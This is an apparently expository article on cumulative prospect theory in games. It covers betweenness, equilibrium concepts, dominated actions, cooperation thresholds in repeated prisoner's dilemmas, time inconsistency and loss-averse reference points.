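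Suppose a device picks action 1 with probability 16/17 and action 2 with probability 1/17. Alice then wins $30,000 with probability 0.01 and $20,000 with probability 0.32. Phade and Anantharam give this mixture a value of 1,022.51, more than either action alone. (Their calculation uses 0.32 as the chance of winning at least $20,000. The correct chance is 0.33, which raises the value to 1,039.15 and leaves the ranking the same.) Under expected utility, the value of the mixture would have to lie between the values of the two actions. The mixture is worth more here because the 1 percent chance of $30,000 gets a weight of 8.2 percent, while the chance of winning anything falls only from 0.34 to 0.33 compared with action 1, which lowers its weight by 0.6 percentage points.

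A mixture can also be worse than both of its parts. Phade and Anantharam take an example from Keskin in which a player has a linear value function and an exponent of 0.5 in Prelec's formula. An even chance of 4.60 or nothing is worth 2.000 to him, and so is an even chance of 3.30 or 1. A coin toss between the two lotteries is worth only 1.985. He is indifferent between the two lotteries but prefers either one to the coin toss, so indifference between actions no longer makes him willing to mix them.

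These examples do not depend on unusual parameters. Phade and Anantharam prove that CPT preferences satisfy betweenness only if w(p) = p, in which case they are expected-utility preferences. The proof compares two lotteries over the same two prizes. One offers only the larger prize, and the other offers a smaller chance of the larger prize but a greater chance of winning something. For any such probabilities, one can choose the prizes so that the lotteries have equal CPT values. Betweenness then requires every mixture of them to have that value too. Applying this requirement at a few simple probabilities gives w(1/2) = 1/2. The same argument, applied to any smaller interval, shows that the weight at its midpoint is the average of the weights at its ends, which makes w a straight line because it is continuous.

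Phade and Anantharam cite several laboratory experiments in which people violated betweenness. They also cite a 1994 paper in which Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho fitted models to data from nine studies and found that CPT and two other alternatives fit the data better than expected utility.

### Two meanings of a mixed strategy

Alice prefers the mixture, but she cannot get it just by tossing a biased coin. If the toss selects action 2, she faces the original choice between the two actions again, prefers action 1 and ignores the coin. She has to commit to the result in advance, for example by asking someone she trusts to run the lottery and carry out the chosen action without consulting her again. Phade and Anantharam call such a committed randomization a black-box strategy. In a repeated game, she would need to commit this way in every round in which she wanted to mix.

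A mixed strategy can also describe what other players believe. Under this interpretation, each player takes one definite action, and the probabilities express the others' uncertainty about which action it is. Vincent Crawford used this idea in *Equilibrium without Independence* (1990), a study of games whose players violate the independence axiom. *On prospects and games* (Di Gaetano, Greco and Rindone, 2013) quotes his definition of an equilibrium in beliefs, in which each player's belief about the other puts probability only on the other's best replies.

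The two readings of a mixed strategy lead to the same equilibria under expected utility, so textbooks can move between them freely, but they can lead to different equilibria under cumulative prospect theory (CPT). Phade and Anantharam distinguish four kinds of equilibrium, according to whether players can commit to a randomizing device and whether the others know exactly what each player has chosen.

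| Equilibrium | What each player chooses | What the others know | Does every finite game have one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Nash equilibrium | One action | The action | No |
| Equilibrium in beliefs (mixed-action equilibrium) | One action | Only how likely each action is | Yes |
| Black-box equilibrium | A randomizing device | The device | No |
| Mixed black-box equilibrium | A randomizing device | Only how likely each device is | Yes |

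Every pure equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the other three kinds. An equilibrium in beliefs need not be a black-box equilibrium, and vice versa.

In *Equilibrium Notions for Agents with Cumulative Prospect Theory Preferences*, Keskin defines a correlated equilibrium for CPT players and proves that equilibria in beliefs exist. They exist because, when two of a player's actions tie for best, any division of probability between them is an acceptable belief about her. The set of acceptable beliefs is therefore convex, as Nash's proof requires. Metzger and Rieger obtain the same result by letting each player weight her opponents' probabilities but not her own.

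Their proof allows the reference point to depend on the strategies, provided it changes continuously with them. Without that condition, even a single person may have no best choice. Suppose she can take a payoff of 1 or 2. Her reference point is 1 if there is any chance that she will take the 1, and 2 if there is none. She enjoys getting 2 only when she compares it with 1, so she wants the chance of taking the 1 to be as small as possible but not zero, and there is no smallest positive chance.

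These results all concern games whose payoffs are certain once everyone has moved. In games with uncertain payoffs, a pure strategy also leads to a lottery, so probability weighting can change a player's best replies even when nobody mixes. *Noncooperative Games With Prospect Theoretic Preferences* (2025) shows that a class of such games still has equilibria and gives a method for computing them.

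### A game with no black-box equilibrium

Crawford saw in 1990 why committed randomization can fail. Players who dislike mixtures, in his words, "may be unwilling to randomize as equilibrium would require", and a game with no pure equilibrium may then have no equilibrium at all. Phade and Anantharam's example for CPT has these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
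| **Top** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |

The column player maximizes expected utility. The row player has a reference point of 0 and a linear value function, and she weights probabilities by Prelec's formula with an exponent of 0.5. If both players maximized expected utility, each would choose each action half the time.

Suppose the row player can commit to a device. As long as Right has a probability below 0.34, her best device plays Top for certain. Above 0.34 it plays Bottom at least 99.6 percent of the time. At 0.34 the two devices are equally good, and everything between them is worse. (She likes the sliver of Top because it gives her a 0.26 percent chance of the 4, which gets a weight of almost 9 percent.)

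The column player mixes only if Top and Bottom are equally likely, and the row player never chooses a randomizing device that makes them so. If she plays Top, he plays Right. She then switches to Bottom, he switches to Left, and she goes back to Top, so no pair of devices is an equilibrium.

Both concepts that involve uncertainty have a solution here. In the equilibrium in beliefs, the row player must be indifferent between her two actions, so 4·w(q) = 1 + 2·w(q), where q is the probability of Left. This gives w(q) = 1/2, so the probability of Left is 0.62 and the probability of Right is 0.38. In the mixed black-box equilibrium, the probability of Right is 0.34. The column player thinks the row player is about equally likely to have committed to Top or to the device that nearly always plays Bottom. Her probability of Top, averaged over the two devices, is one half, which keeps him indifferent.

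Di Gaetano and colleagues worked out when this problem arises in two-by-two games where the row player's payoffs have the same order as here. They approximate the 1992 weighting function with a simpler one that also raises probabilities below about one third and lowers those above it. Their condition depends on the ratio of what the row player gains by choosing Top if the column player plays Left to what she loses by it if he plays Right. If the ratio is at least 2, her best reply changes smoothly with his probabilities, so she will mix when an equilibrium requires it. Below 2, her best reply jumps from one pure action to the other.

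In the game above the ratio is (4 − 3)/(1 − 0) = 1, so the simpler function also gives a jump. If Top and Left paid 6, the ratio would be 3 and the problem would disappear. At a ratio of 2, an expected-utility player is indifferent when Left has a probability of one third, which is where overweighting turns into underweighting. Players like to spread their chances over outcomes whose small probabilities they overweight, but not at higher probabilities.

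### The effect on a two-by-two game

In the game from the discussion of reference points, Top gives the row player 4 against Left and 0 against Right, while Bottom gives her 0 against Left and 1 against Right. The game above differs only in that Bottom gives her 3 against Left. Without probability weighting, the column player in the reference-point game chose Left with probability 0.20 under risk-neutral expected utility and 0.23 at a reference point of 0.

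With weighting, we look for an equilibrium in beliefs. Let q be the row player's belief that the column player chooses Left. Top wins 4 with probability q and Bottom wins 1 with probability 1 − q, so her two actions are equally good when

w(q)·4^0.88 = w(1 − q).

The 1992 weighting function has the same denominator at q as at 1 − q, so the denominators cancel, leaving

(1 − q)/q = 4^(0.88/0.61) = 7.39,

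and q is 0.12. At this belief she gives the 12 percent chance of winning 4 a weight of 20 percent and the 88 percent chance of winning 1 a weight of 69 percent. Top therefore looks better to her than it would without weighting, and Left has to be less likely to keep her indifferent. Her own probability of Top stays at one half, because weighting does not change which of the column player's two chances of winning 1 is the larger. For the same reason weighting has no effect in a symmetric game such as matching pennies, where the equilibrium remains an even mix for both players.

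Reference points and weighting can be combined in the same way. The table shows the column player's probability of Left in each case.

| Row player's reference point | Without weighting | With weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Weighting lowers the probability by 0.07 to 0.11 at each of these reference points. At a reference point of 1, it roughly offsets the effect of loss aversion, bringing the probability back close to the expected-utility figure of 0.20. If column players choose Left about a quarter of the time, the cause could therefore be a shifted reference point alone, or weighting with a reference point of 1.

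An equilibrium in beliefs also predicts less than these exact numbers suggest. Di Gaetano and colleagues quote a remark in Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein's textbook that such an equilibrium implies only that each player takes a best reply to the equilibrium beliefs. In this game both of the row player's actions are best replies, so any mix of the two is consistent with the equilibrium. The 0.12 predicts how often people choose Left only if beliefs match the frequencies of actual play, over many rounds or across many people. If they do, the row player earns 0.68 on average, compared with 0.80 under expected utility.

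The numbers change again if the row player can commit to a device. At q = 0.12, Top and Bottom are each worth 0.69 to her, but an even mixture of them is worth 0.76. The mixture halves her chance of winning 4 from 12 to 6 percent, but the weight on that chance falls only from 0.20 to 0.14. Her best device at this belief plays Top about a third of the time. Left must have a probability of 0.14 for her to choose the even odds that the column player needs. The game therefore has a black-box equilibrium, unlike the game in which Bottom pays 3 against Left.

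Theorists call this game Ochs' game, after Jack Ochs, who ran experiments on games of this type. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, report that a doctoral thesis by Leclerc gives a lower probability of Left, about 0.05. They describe two of Leclerc's equilibrium concepts. In his prospect-theory Nash equilibrium, each player's mixture is the best of all mixtures, as in a black-box equilibrium. In his prospect-theory equilibrium in beliefs, each player's mixture is an average of such best mixtures. Despite its name, this second concept matches the mixed black-box equilibrium, not the equilibrium in beliefs over single actions that gives 0.12. Leclerc also proved that every finite game has an equilibrium of this second kind, even when reference points vary continuously with play within fixed bounds.

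The change of concept does not explain the gap, however. With a reference point of 0 and the 1992 parameters, letting players commit to devices raises the figure from 0.12 to 0.14. Leclerc also found that the game has no equilibrium of his Nash type, but it has one with those settings. He must have used a different reference point or different parameters, which Waldner and colleagues do not report when they quote his result. A higher reference point would narrow the gap, since the figure is 0.08 at a reference point of 4, and so would stronger weighting. For single actions and a reference point of 0, a probability of 0.05 requires an exponent of about 0.41 in the weighting function, compared with 0.61 for Tversky and Kahneman's median student. Neither of the two probabilities corrects the other, because they are solutions to different problems.

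### Dominated actions

An action is strictly dominated if another one pays more whatever the opponent does. In Metzger and Rieger's model, players who follow the 1979 version of prospect theory never choose such an action, but players who follow the cumulative version (CPT) sometimes do. This is surprising because CPT was designed to stop people from choosing worse lotteries.

Their argument for the 1979 version is that the opponent's actions have the same probabilities whichever action the player takes, so each column gets the same weight for all of her actions. An action that pays more in every column must then have a higher total. In the earlier example with two 5 percent chances, the 1979 version favored the worse lottery because the two lotteries divided the probability differently.

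Under CPT the weight of a column depends on how its payoff ranks among the other payoffs of the same action, so it can differ from one action to another. In Metzger and Rieger's example, Sally has a reference point of 7, and her opponent plays Left and Right with equal probability. These are her payoffs for two of her three actions:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5 | 5 |
| **Bottom** | 6 | 7 |

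Top pays Sally 5 in both columns, and Bottom pays her 6 in one and 7 in the other. Her value function is v(x) = x, and her weighting function has an exponent of 0.5, which gives a probability of one half a weight of 0.354. Top's payoff is the same in either column, so its weights sum to 1 and its value is 5. Under Bottom, the 6 counts as a loss and the 7 as a gain, so cumulative prospect theory (CPT) weights them separately, and Bottom's value is 0.354 × 6 + 0.354 × 7 = 4.60. If these were her only actions, Sally would choose Top even though Bottom pays more in both columns.

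By contrast, Di Gaetano and colleagues prove that a dominant action remains a player's best choice under CPT in every two-by-two game, with any weighting function. Sally has only Top and Bottom to choose from, so her game is two-by-two and should fall under their theorem.

The two results differ in the value they give to the reference point. Di Gaetano and colleagues take payoffs already in units of value, with gains above zero and losses below it, so an outcome at the reference point has a value of zero. Metzger and Rieger require the value function to rise with the payoff but don't require it to be zero at the reference point, and Sally gives her reference payoff of 7 a value of 7. The weights for Bottom sum to only 0.71, and because every value in her table is positive, the missing weight makes Bottom less attractive.

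If we use v(x) = x − 7 instead, Top is worth −2 and Bottom −0.354, so she chooses Bottom. In standard CPT, where the reference point has a value of zero, a player likewise chooses an action that pays more in every column, whatever the size of the game. The value of an action rises with the chance of gaining at least any given amount and falls with the chance of losing at least any given amount. Such an action gives at least as high a chance of each of these gains and no higher a chance of each of these losses. In a single prisoner's dilemma, a CPT player therefore defects whatever she believes about the other player.

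Metzger and Rieger have another example, which does not depend on this choice of value function. Here a mixture of two actions dominates a third, and the reference point is 0:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 1 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 3 |

Middle pays 1 for certain, but an even mixture of Top and Bottom averages 1.5 against either column, so a risk-neutral expected-utility player never chooses Middle. Suppose a CPT player with a linear value function and a weighting exponent of one third thinks Left and Right are equally likely. She gives a probability of one half a weight of 0.198, so Top and Bottom are worth 0.60 each to her, and she prefers Middle. Committing to a randomizing device would not help her, since the even mixture also wins 3 with probability one half and is worth the same 0.60.

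This violation is real, but it requires very strong probability weighting. With a linear value function, the weighting exponent must be below about 0.47. At the median estimate of 0.61, Top is worth 1.26 to her, so she avoids Middle. The violation also requires at least three actions, because when she has only two, a mixture can dominate one only if the other already does.

A player who follows the 1979 version chooses Top or Bottom in this game even with the strong weighting, because Middle is worth only 0.198 + 0.198 = 0.40 to her. Metzger and Rieger conclude that the older version may be the mathematically better theory for games. But it gives the right answer here because it values a sure payoff of 1 at 0.40. If the opponent had only one action, she would value the same sure payoff at 1. Splitting one of his actions into two identical copies would therefore change how much she values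 her own actions without changing what she could win or lose. CPT avoids this problem because it weights the total chance of doing at least as well as each outcome.

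## How framing and weighting move the threshold for cooperation

A CPT player defects in a single prisoner's dilemma whatever she believes about the other player. In the repeated game, she compares a gain now with losses in later rounds that may never come, and both framing and probability weighting affect this comparison. With payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0, a risk-neutral expected-utility player follows the trigger strategy if the continuation probability δ is at least 0.25. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) notes that theorists usually take a higher threshold to mean that players are less likely to reach and sustain cooperation.

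### The threshold at different reference points

Suppose first that she doesn't weight probabilities and that she values each round's payoff separately, against a fixed reference point r. The formula for the threshold still applies, with values in place of payoffs:

threshold = [v(5 − r) − v(4 − r)] / [v(5 − r) − v(1 − r)].

At a reference point of 4, the payoff of 5 is a gain of 1, and the payoff of 4 has a value of 0. The payoff of 1 is a loss of 3, with a value of −2.25 × 3^0.88 = −5.92. The threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 5.92), or about 0.14.

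| Reference point | Value gained by defecting now | Value lost in each later round | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (risk-neutral expected utility) | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 2.39 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1 | 5.92 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 5.37 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.61 | 4.67 | 0.26 |

With a reference point of 0, diminishing sensitivity shrinks the difference between payoffs of 4 and 5 proportionally a little more than the difference between 1 and 4, which makes defecting slightly less tempting.

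With a reference point of 4, the player regards the cooperative payoff as normal. Defecting brings her a small gain once, followed by a loss in every later round as punishment. Loss aversion multiplies the weight of those losses by 2.25 and leaves the gain from defecting unchanged. Loss aversion accounts for the whole effect. With a loss-aversion coefficient of 1, the threshold at this reference point would be 0.28, making cooperation harder to sustain than under expected utility.

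When the reference point is 5, mutual cooperation is itself a loss. The loss-aversion factor of 2.25 now multiplies both the temptation and the punishment, so it cancels. This leaves diminishing sensitivity, which works against cooperation when outcomes are losses. The first unit of loss, which a player avoids by defecting, hurts most, and the further fall from 4 to 1 hurts less per unit.

With any reference point between 2 and 4, the threshold is between 0.14 and 0.16, but it rises quickly for reference points above 4 and reaches 0.24 at 4.5. For a player with a reference point of 5, adding one unit to every payoff has the same effect as lowering the reference point to 4, so it halves the threshold. For a player with a reference point of 10, adding ten units to every payoff only lowers the threshold from 0.26 to 0.24.

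Snijders and Raub (1998) showed in *Revolution and Risk* that risk aversion makes cooperation easier to sustain in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If people are risk averse for gains and risk seeking for losses, the conditions for cooperation are less restrictive when payoffs are gains than when they are losses, as in the rows for 0 and 5. They call the result counterintuitive, presumably because cooperating looks like the risky choice. But the threshold assumes a partner who will cooperate until someone defects, and a player whose value function flattens cares less about turning a 4 into a 5 than about keeping the 4. *The effect of nonlinear utility on behaviour in repeated prisoner's dilemmas* (2010) adds that loss aversion also helps when a game has both positive and negative outcomes, as it does here at a reference point of 4.

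The threshold is 0.14 only if she keeps judging the payoff of 1 against 4 throughout the permanent punishment. If she got used to the 1, the punishment would hurt less and the threshold would be higher.

### Weighting the chance of another round

In the opposite case, a player weights probabilities but has a linear value function and a reference point of 0, so every payoff is a gain. The game ends at random, which is her only reason to discount later payoffs. She values her total payoff from the whole game as one lottery and expects to keep to her plan. The following derivation uses the 1992 formulas under these assumptions and is not a published result.

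Let x₀ be her payoff now and xₜ her payoff t rounds from now. The chance that the game lasts that long is δᵗ. Because no payoff is negative, a longer game never gives her a smaller total, so the outcomes are already in order. The decision weight on a game that stops exactly t rounds from now is w(δᵗ) − w(δᵗ⁺¹). The payoff xₜ is part of the total in that game and in every longer one. When we add up the weights of all these games, everything cancels except w(δᵗ), and the value of the total is

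x₀ + w(δ)·x₁ + w(δ²)·x₂ + w(δ³)·x₃ + …

Let W be the sum of the weights on later rounds. Against a partner who plays the trigger strategy, cooperating forever is worth 4 + 4W and defecting is worth 5 + W, so a player cooperates if W is at least 1/3. Under expected utility, W is the expected number of later rounds, δ/(1 − δ), which reaches 1/3 at δ = 0.25. With the 1992 weighting function, W reaches 1/3 at δ = 0.138.

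| Rounds from now | Chance of reaching the round at δ = 0.138 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.138 | 0.218 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.0026 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.008 |
| 5 and later | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.160 | 0.33 |

She weights the later rounds as if there were twice as many as she can expect. About a third of that weight falls on rounds after the next one, each of which has less than a 2 percent chance of being played. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may simply ignore chances that small. If she ignored any chance below 5 percent, the threshold would be about 0.22, where the second round from now has a 5 percent chance of being played.

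Weighting matters less in games that need a higher continuation probability. In a prisoner's dilemma with an expected-utility threshold of 0.50, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.41 with weighting.

She could also value each round separately, as a lottery that pays xₜ with probability δᵗ and otherwise nothing. With a linear value function and no losses, this gives the same sum and the same threshold. With a curved value function, the two methods give different thresholds. Without weighting, the 1992 curve gives a threshold of 0.24 if she applies it to each round and 0.26 if she applies it to the total. The second is higher because a long run of cooperation produces a large total, where each extra unit is worth less to her. With weighting, the thresholds are 0.12 and 0.15.

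Valuing each round separately makes it easy to combine framing and probability weighting. The table uses all the 1992 parameters and counts a round that is never played as neither a gain nor a loss.

| Reference point | Threshold without weighting | Threshold with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

At a reference point of 5, the two effects push in opposite directions, and weighting is the stronger.

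### A promise she will not keep

These thresholds assume that she keeps to her plan, but a player who weights probabilities may not want to. *General Stopping Behaviors of Naive and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents* (2017) explains that the probability of a future event changes as time passes, and the degree of distortion changes with it because the weighting function is nonlinear. Today she gives the round after next a weight of w(δ²). If the next round arrives, that later round is only one step away, and she gives it a weight of w(δ).

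Suppose δ = 0.12, just below her threshold. Both players defect today, and her partner proposes that they start playing the trigger strategy in the next round. Seen from today, defecting in that round would gain her 1 unit with a weight of 0.204, but she would lose 3 units in each round after that. The weights of those later rounds sum to 0.095, so the weighted loss is 0.286. This is larger than the gain, so she agrees to the proposal and intends to cooperate. But if the next round arrives, the gain of 1 is certain and the later rounds have a total weight of 0.299, so she defects because the weighted loss is only 0.90.

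An expected-utility player would never change her mind in this way, because moving one round forward divides both the gain and the loss by δ and leaves their comparison unchanged. The CPT player breaks such promises whenever δ is between about 0.08 and 0.14.

Economists say she has diminishing impatience, meaning that a delay matters more to her if it starts now than if it starts later. At δ = 0.12, the weight falls by a factor of 4.9 between this round and the next but only 3.0 between the next round and the one after. In 2008 Yoram Halevy proposed that this pattern arises because only the present is certain. Saito's comment on Halevy's article, also titled *Strotz Meets Allais*, showed that one direction of Halevy's main theorem was false. In the corrected version, diminishing impatience is equivalent to the certainty effect, the extra weight people give to a sure outcome. Strong diminishing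 impatience, where each further delay matters less than the one before, is equivalent to the common ratio effect, in which people switch to the larger prize when both chances of winning shrink in the same proportion. The 1992 weights show only the weaker pattern here, because the factor rises from 3.0 to 3.4 one round later. *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time* (Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito, 2019) gave the first complete account of that relation.

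A 1995 experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma supports the idea that people favor immediate payments because they are certain. When both payments were certain, 82 percent of subjects preferred 100 guilders now to 110 guilders in four weeks. When each payment had a 50 percent chance of being made, 39 percent preferred the immediate payment. If impatience alone explained the preference, lowering both chances equally should not have changed it.

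### Players who foresee their own change of mind

Whether this inconsistency undermines cooperation depends on what a player knows about herself. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) uses a standard division into three types. A committed player makes a plan and is bound by it. A naive player chooses the best plan afresh each round without noticing that she keeps revising it. A sophisticated player foresees her revisions and chooses only plans she will carry out. The gap between naive and sophisticated behavior grows with the strength of the probability weighting.

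Naive and committed players have the same threshold for keeping to the trigger strategy, 0.138. The naive player faces the same future in every round the game reaches as she did at the start, so she again finds that cooperating is best. She doesn't plan to defect later either, because at the threshold she would gain 0.218 and lose 0.35 by defecting in the next round. Defecting is always most tempting in the current round, so if she cooperates once, she will cooperate every time.

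Ascending auctions lack this regularity because the price rises at each step and the bidder faces a new comparison. In *Dynamic consistency, revelations in auctions and the structure of preferences*, Karni and Safra (1989) found that dynamically consistent bidding in these auctions is equivalent to maximizing expected utility.

Karni and Safra (1988), in *Ascending Bid Auctions with Behaviorally Consistent Bidders*, propose treating a sophisticated player at different decision points as different agents, each of whom acts in her own interest. They call a player behaviorally consistent if she never chooses a course of action that she knows she will abandon.

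In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player's best move now can therefore depend on what she expects to do later, even though her partner's strategy is fixed. If she trusts her later selves to cooperate, cooperating now is best when W ≥ 1/3, as before. If she expects to defect in the next round, cooperating now gives her 4 today and 5 in the next round, while defecting now gives her 5 today and 1 in the next round. Everything after that is the same. Cooperating now is then better only if 4·w(δ) ≥ 1, which requires δ to be at least 0.18. When δ is between 0.14 and 0.18, always cooperating and defecting at once are both consistent, and she has a good reason to defect now if she doubts her own future cooperation. Under expected utility, both conditions give a threshold of 0.25, so there is no such range.

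A sophisticated player can work backward from a known last period to a definite answer. A game that ends at random has no such period, so both answers remain possible.

Chade and colleagues (2008), in *Repeated games with present biased preferences*, studied the closest published case, repeated games whose players have an extra preference for the present but don't distort probabilities. They compared subgame-perfect equilibrium with an equilibrium among each player's successive selves and found that the two concepts differ but lead to the same paths of play and payoffs. Kim and Li (2022), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Time-Dependent Discounting*, extended the folk theorem to increasingly patient players, both time-consistent and time-inconsistent. With a linear value function, w(δᵗ) is formally a time-dependent discount factor, so it seems likely that the folk theorem still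 holds under probability weighting, but that weighting changes how patient players must be.

### Two ways to stay consistent

A player can avoid inconsistency by valuing the game one step at a time. She works out what the rest of the game is worth to her if it continues, treats that as a single prize, and weights only the chance δ of getting it. Cooperating forever is then worth 4/(1 − w(δ)), and w(δ) replaces δ in the ordinary threshold formula. She cooperates if w(δ) ≥ 1/4, so her threshold for δ is 0.18.

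In games that require more patience, the effect reverses, because the weighting function lowers probabilities above about one third. In the game with an expected-utility threshold of 0.50, a player who values one step at a time needs a δ of at least 0.65, while one who values the total needs only 0.41. Probability weighting can therefore make cooperation easier or harder in the same game.

The two players differ in whether they treat a chance of a chance as a single chance with the probabilities multiplied. The player who values the total does, as do most models of non-expected utility in games, according to *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility*. The only direct experimental test, *Probability Biases in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Yeganloo, 2022), reports that people who overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones cooperated more than expected-utility subjects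 at every continuation probability. Valuing one step at a time would imply less cooperation than expected utility at any continuation probability above one third.

In 1989, Mark Machina proposed a different remedy in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. A player's later preferences are her original ones, conditioned on the risks she has already borne, so she always wants to carry out her plan. At δ = 0.12, once the next round arrives she gives the round after it a weight of w(δ²)/w(δ) = 0.33, where a player who recalculated from scratch would give it 0.20. She therefore keeps the promise that the recalculating player breaks. The drawback is that two people who face identical futures may choose differently because one of them took a risk earlier.

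*Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences* (Border and Segal, 1994) raises a difficulty for this remedy. If preferences are differentiable, a player who is consistent in Machina's sense comes arbitrarily close to expected utility after an event of low probability. Reaching a late round of a repeated game is such an event. At δ = 0.14, the chance of reaching even the fifth round is 0.0004. After enough rounds, her threshold would be close to 0.25 again, and she would defect at any lower continuation probability. The trigger strategy is an equilibrium only if players are willing to follow it in every round, so probability weighting would not lower the threshold even in the first round.

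This argument does not apply to the 1992 weighting function, because that function is infinitely steep at zero. The weight on the next round, relative to the current one, approaches δ^0.61, which is 0.30 at δ = 0.138, and the player keeps cooperating. So for Machina's player, the lower threshold depends on the shape of the curve at probabilities far below any that Tversky and Kahneman measured.

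## Reference points that move from round to round

People get used to what they earn, and a fixed reference point doesn't capture this. Someone who has earned 1 for twenty rounds may no longer feel the next 1 as a loss. In the model in Shalev's (1998) *Loss Aversion in Repeated Games*, players adjust fully and immediately, so each round's payoff becomes the reference point for the next round. In his loss-aversion equilibrium, by contrast, a single reference point settles within one game.

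A player who earns v₁, v₂, …, v_T in a game of T rounds values the whole stream at

u = (1/T) · [α·(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T) − (1 − α)·λ·F],

where F is the sum of all the falls from one round to the next. Rises and repeated payoffs add nothing to F, so the stream 4, 5, 1, 3 has an F of 4. The coefficient λ measures how much she minds a fall. The constant α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the payoffs themselves (Shalev calls them material payoffs) count beside the falls. At α = 1 only payoffs matter, which is the standard model without discounting, and at α = 0 only falls matter. If play is random, she values each possible stream by the formula and takes the expected value, with no probability weighting.

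Most of the results depend on λ and α only through the ratio

c = λ(1 − α)/α,

which is the number of units of payoff that a fall of one unit costs her, on top of the lower payoff itself. Tversky and Kahneman's median loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 corresponds to a c of 1.25.

### Cooperation in a game with a known end

Two players play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 4, 1 and 0 for a number of rounds they both know. If they maximize expected utility, they defect in every round, because their earlier moves cannot change how they play the last one.

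In Shalev's model, a player's choice in the second-to-last round affects the last round because it sets her reference point. Suppose that her partner cooperates until the last round as long as she does, and defects forever once she has defected. Both defect in the last round in any case, since defecting then gives a higher payoff and there is no later round in which their payoffs could fall. If she cooperates until then, her payoff drops by 3 at the end, from 4 to 1. If she defects one round earlier, it drops by 4, from 5 to 1. The table shows her choices in a ten-round game with c = 1.25.

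| Her plan | Payoffs | Sum of payoffs | Total fall | Sum minus 1.25 × fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until the last round | 4 nine times, then 1 | 37 | 3 | 33.25 |
| Defect from round 9 | 4 eight times, then 5, 1 | 38 | 4 | 33.00 |
| Defect from round 8 | 4 seven times, then 5, 1, 1 | 35 | 4 | 30.00 |

Defecting in the last round but one gains 1 unit of payoff and adds 1 unit to the fall. She therefore cooperates if c ≥ 1, which in terms of the original constants is

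λ(1 − α) ≥ α.

Defecting earlier adds the same unit to the fall in payoff but brings more rounds of punishment, so it is never more tempting. Once someone has defected, defecting again is the best reply whatever the last payoff was, so the threat of punishment is credible. The condition does not depend on the length of the game, and the median estimate of 2.25 narrowly satisfies it.

Shalev's own example uses simpler strategies. Both players cooperate in every round but the last, whatever the other does. A player who faces such a partner can defect from the beginning and earn 5 in every round until the end. Over the whole game she gains T − 1 units of payoff, and her final fall is still only one unit larger. The strategies are therefore an equilibrium only if

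λ(1 − α) ≥ α(T − 1),

so α has to shrink as the game grows longer. With λ = 1.25, it can be at most 0.56 in a two-round game, 0.12 in a ten-round game and 0.012 in a game of a hundred rounds. With trigger punishment the limit is 0.56 at any length.

When players cooperate under Shalev's simpler strategies, they would do at least as well if both defected from the start. Cooperating until the last round is worth 4T − 3 − 3c to each player, and mutual defection throughout is worth T, because the payoff of a player who always earns 1 never falls. Cooperation is therefore better only if c is below T − 1, but the strategies are an equilibrium only if c is at least T − 1. Cooperation that benefits both players requires the trigger punishment and a c between 1 and T − 1. Mutual defection in every round remains an equilibrium, and Shalev concludes that loss aversion "enables cooperation, but does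 not necessarily induce it".

Suppose that gains count too, and that a rise of one unit is worth g units of payoff to her, with g smaller than c. Over any stream of payoffs, the total rise equals the total fall plus the last payoff minus the first. Counting rises therefore reduces the net penalty for a one-unit fall from c to c − g. It also lowers the value of a high payoff in the first round, because a higher start leaves less room to rise and more room to fall.

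In a game of at least three rounds, the condition for cooperating until the last round becomes c − g ≥ 1, because the defector now also gains from the rise from 4 to 5. If falls weigh 2.25 times as much as rises (c = 2.25g), g must be at least 0.8, so changes in payoff must matter nearly as much as the payoffs themselves. If g is above 1, defecting in every round is no longer an equilibrium. A player whose partner always defects could cooperate in the first round, giving up 1 unit for a payoff of 0, and then gain more than 1 unit from the rise to 1 when she defects in the second.

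**If the end is random.** The model also bears on the threshold for the continuation probability δ. With rises ignored again, a player who defects against the trigger strategy has a single fall of 4 one round later, so she cooperates when

4/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ) − 4cδ.

At c = 1.25 the threshold is 0.12, compared with 0.13 for a player with the same loss aversion, a reference point fixed at 4 and no diminishing sensitivity. A player whose reference point adjusts gets used to the 1, so she feels no loss after the first round of punishment. But she has also got used to the 5, so the first round hurts more, and at such low continuation probabilities that round carries most of the weight. Reference points that adjust this fast do not make cooperation harder to sustain than a fixed one at 4.

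### Losing first, and missing each other on purpose

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Under expected utility, every equilibrium of the repeated game has both players choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability in every round.

If Shalev's players meet twice, they still mix evenly in the second round, since each prefers winning to losing whatever happened in the first. A player who won the first round then has an even chance of falling from 1 to −1, while a player who lost it can't fall. Winning first is therefore worth 1 − c over the two rounds and losing first is worth −1, so a player with a c above 2 would rather lose the first round, while one with a c of 1.25 would rather win it. If both want to lose, they also mix evenly in the first round, because one of them still has to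 win.

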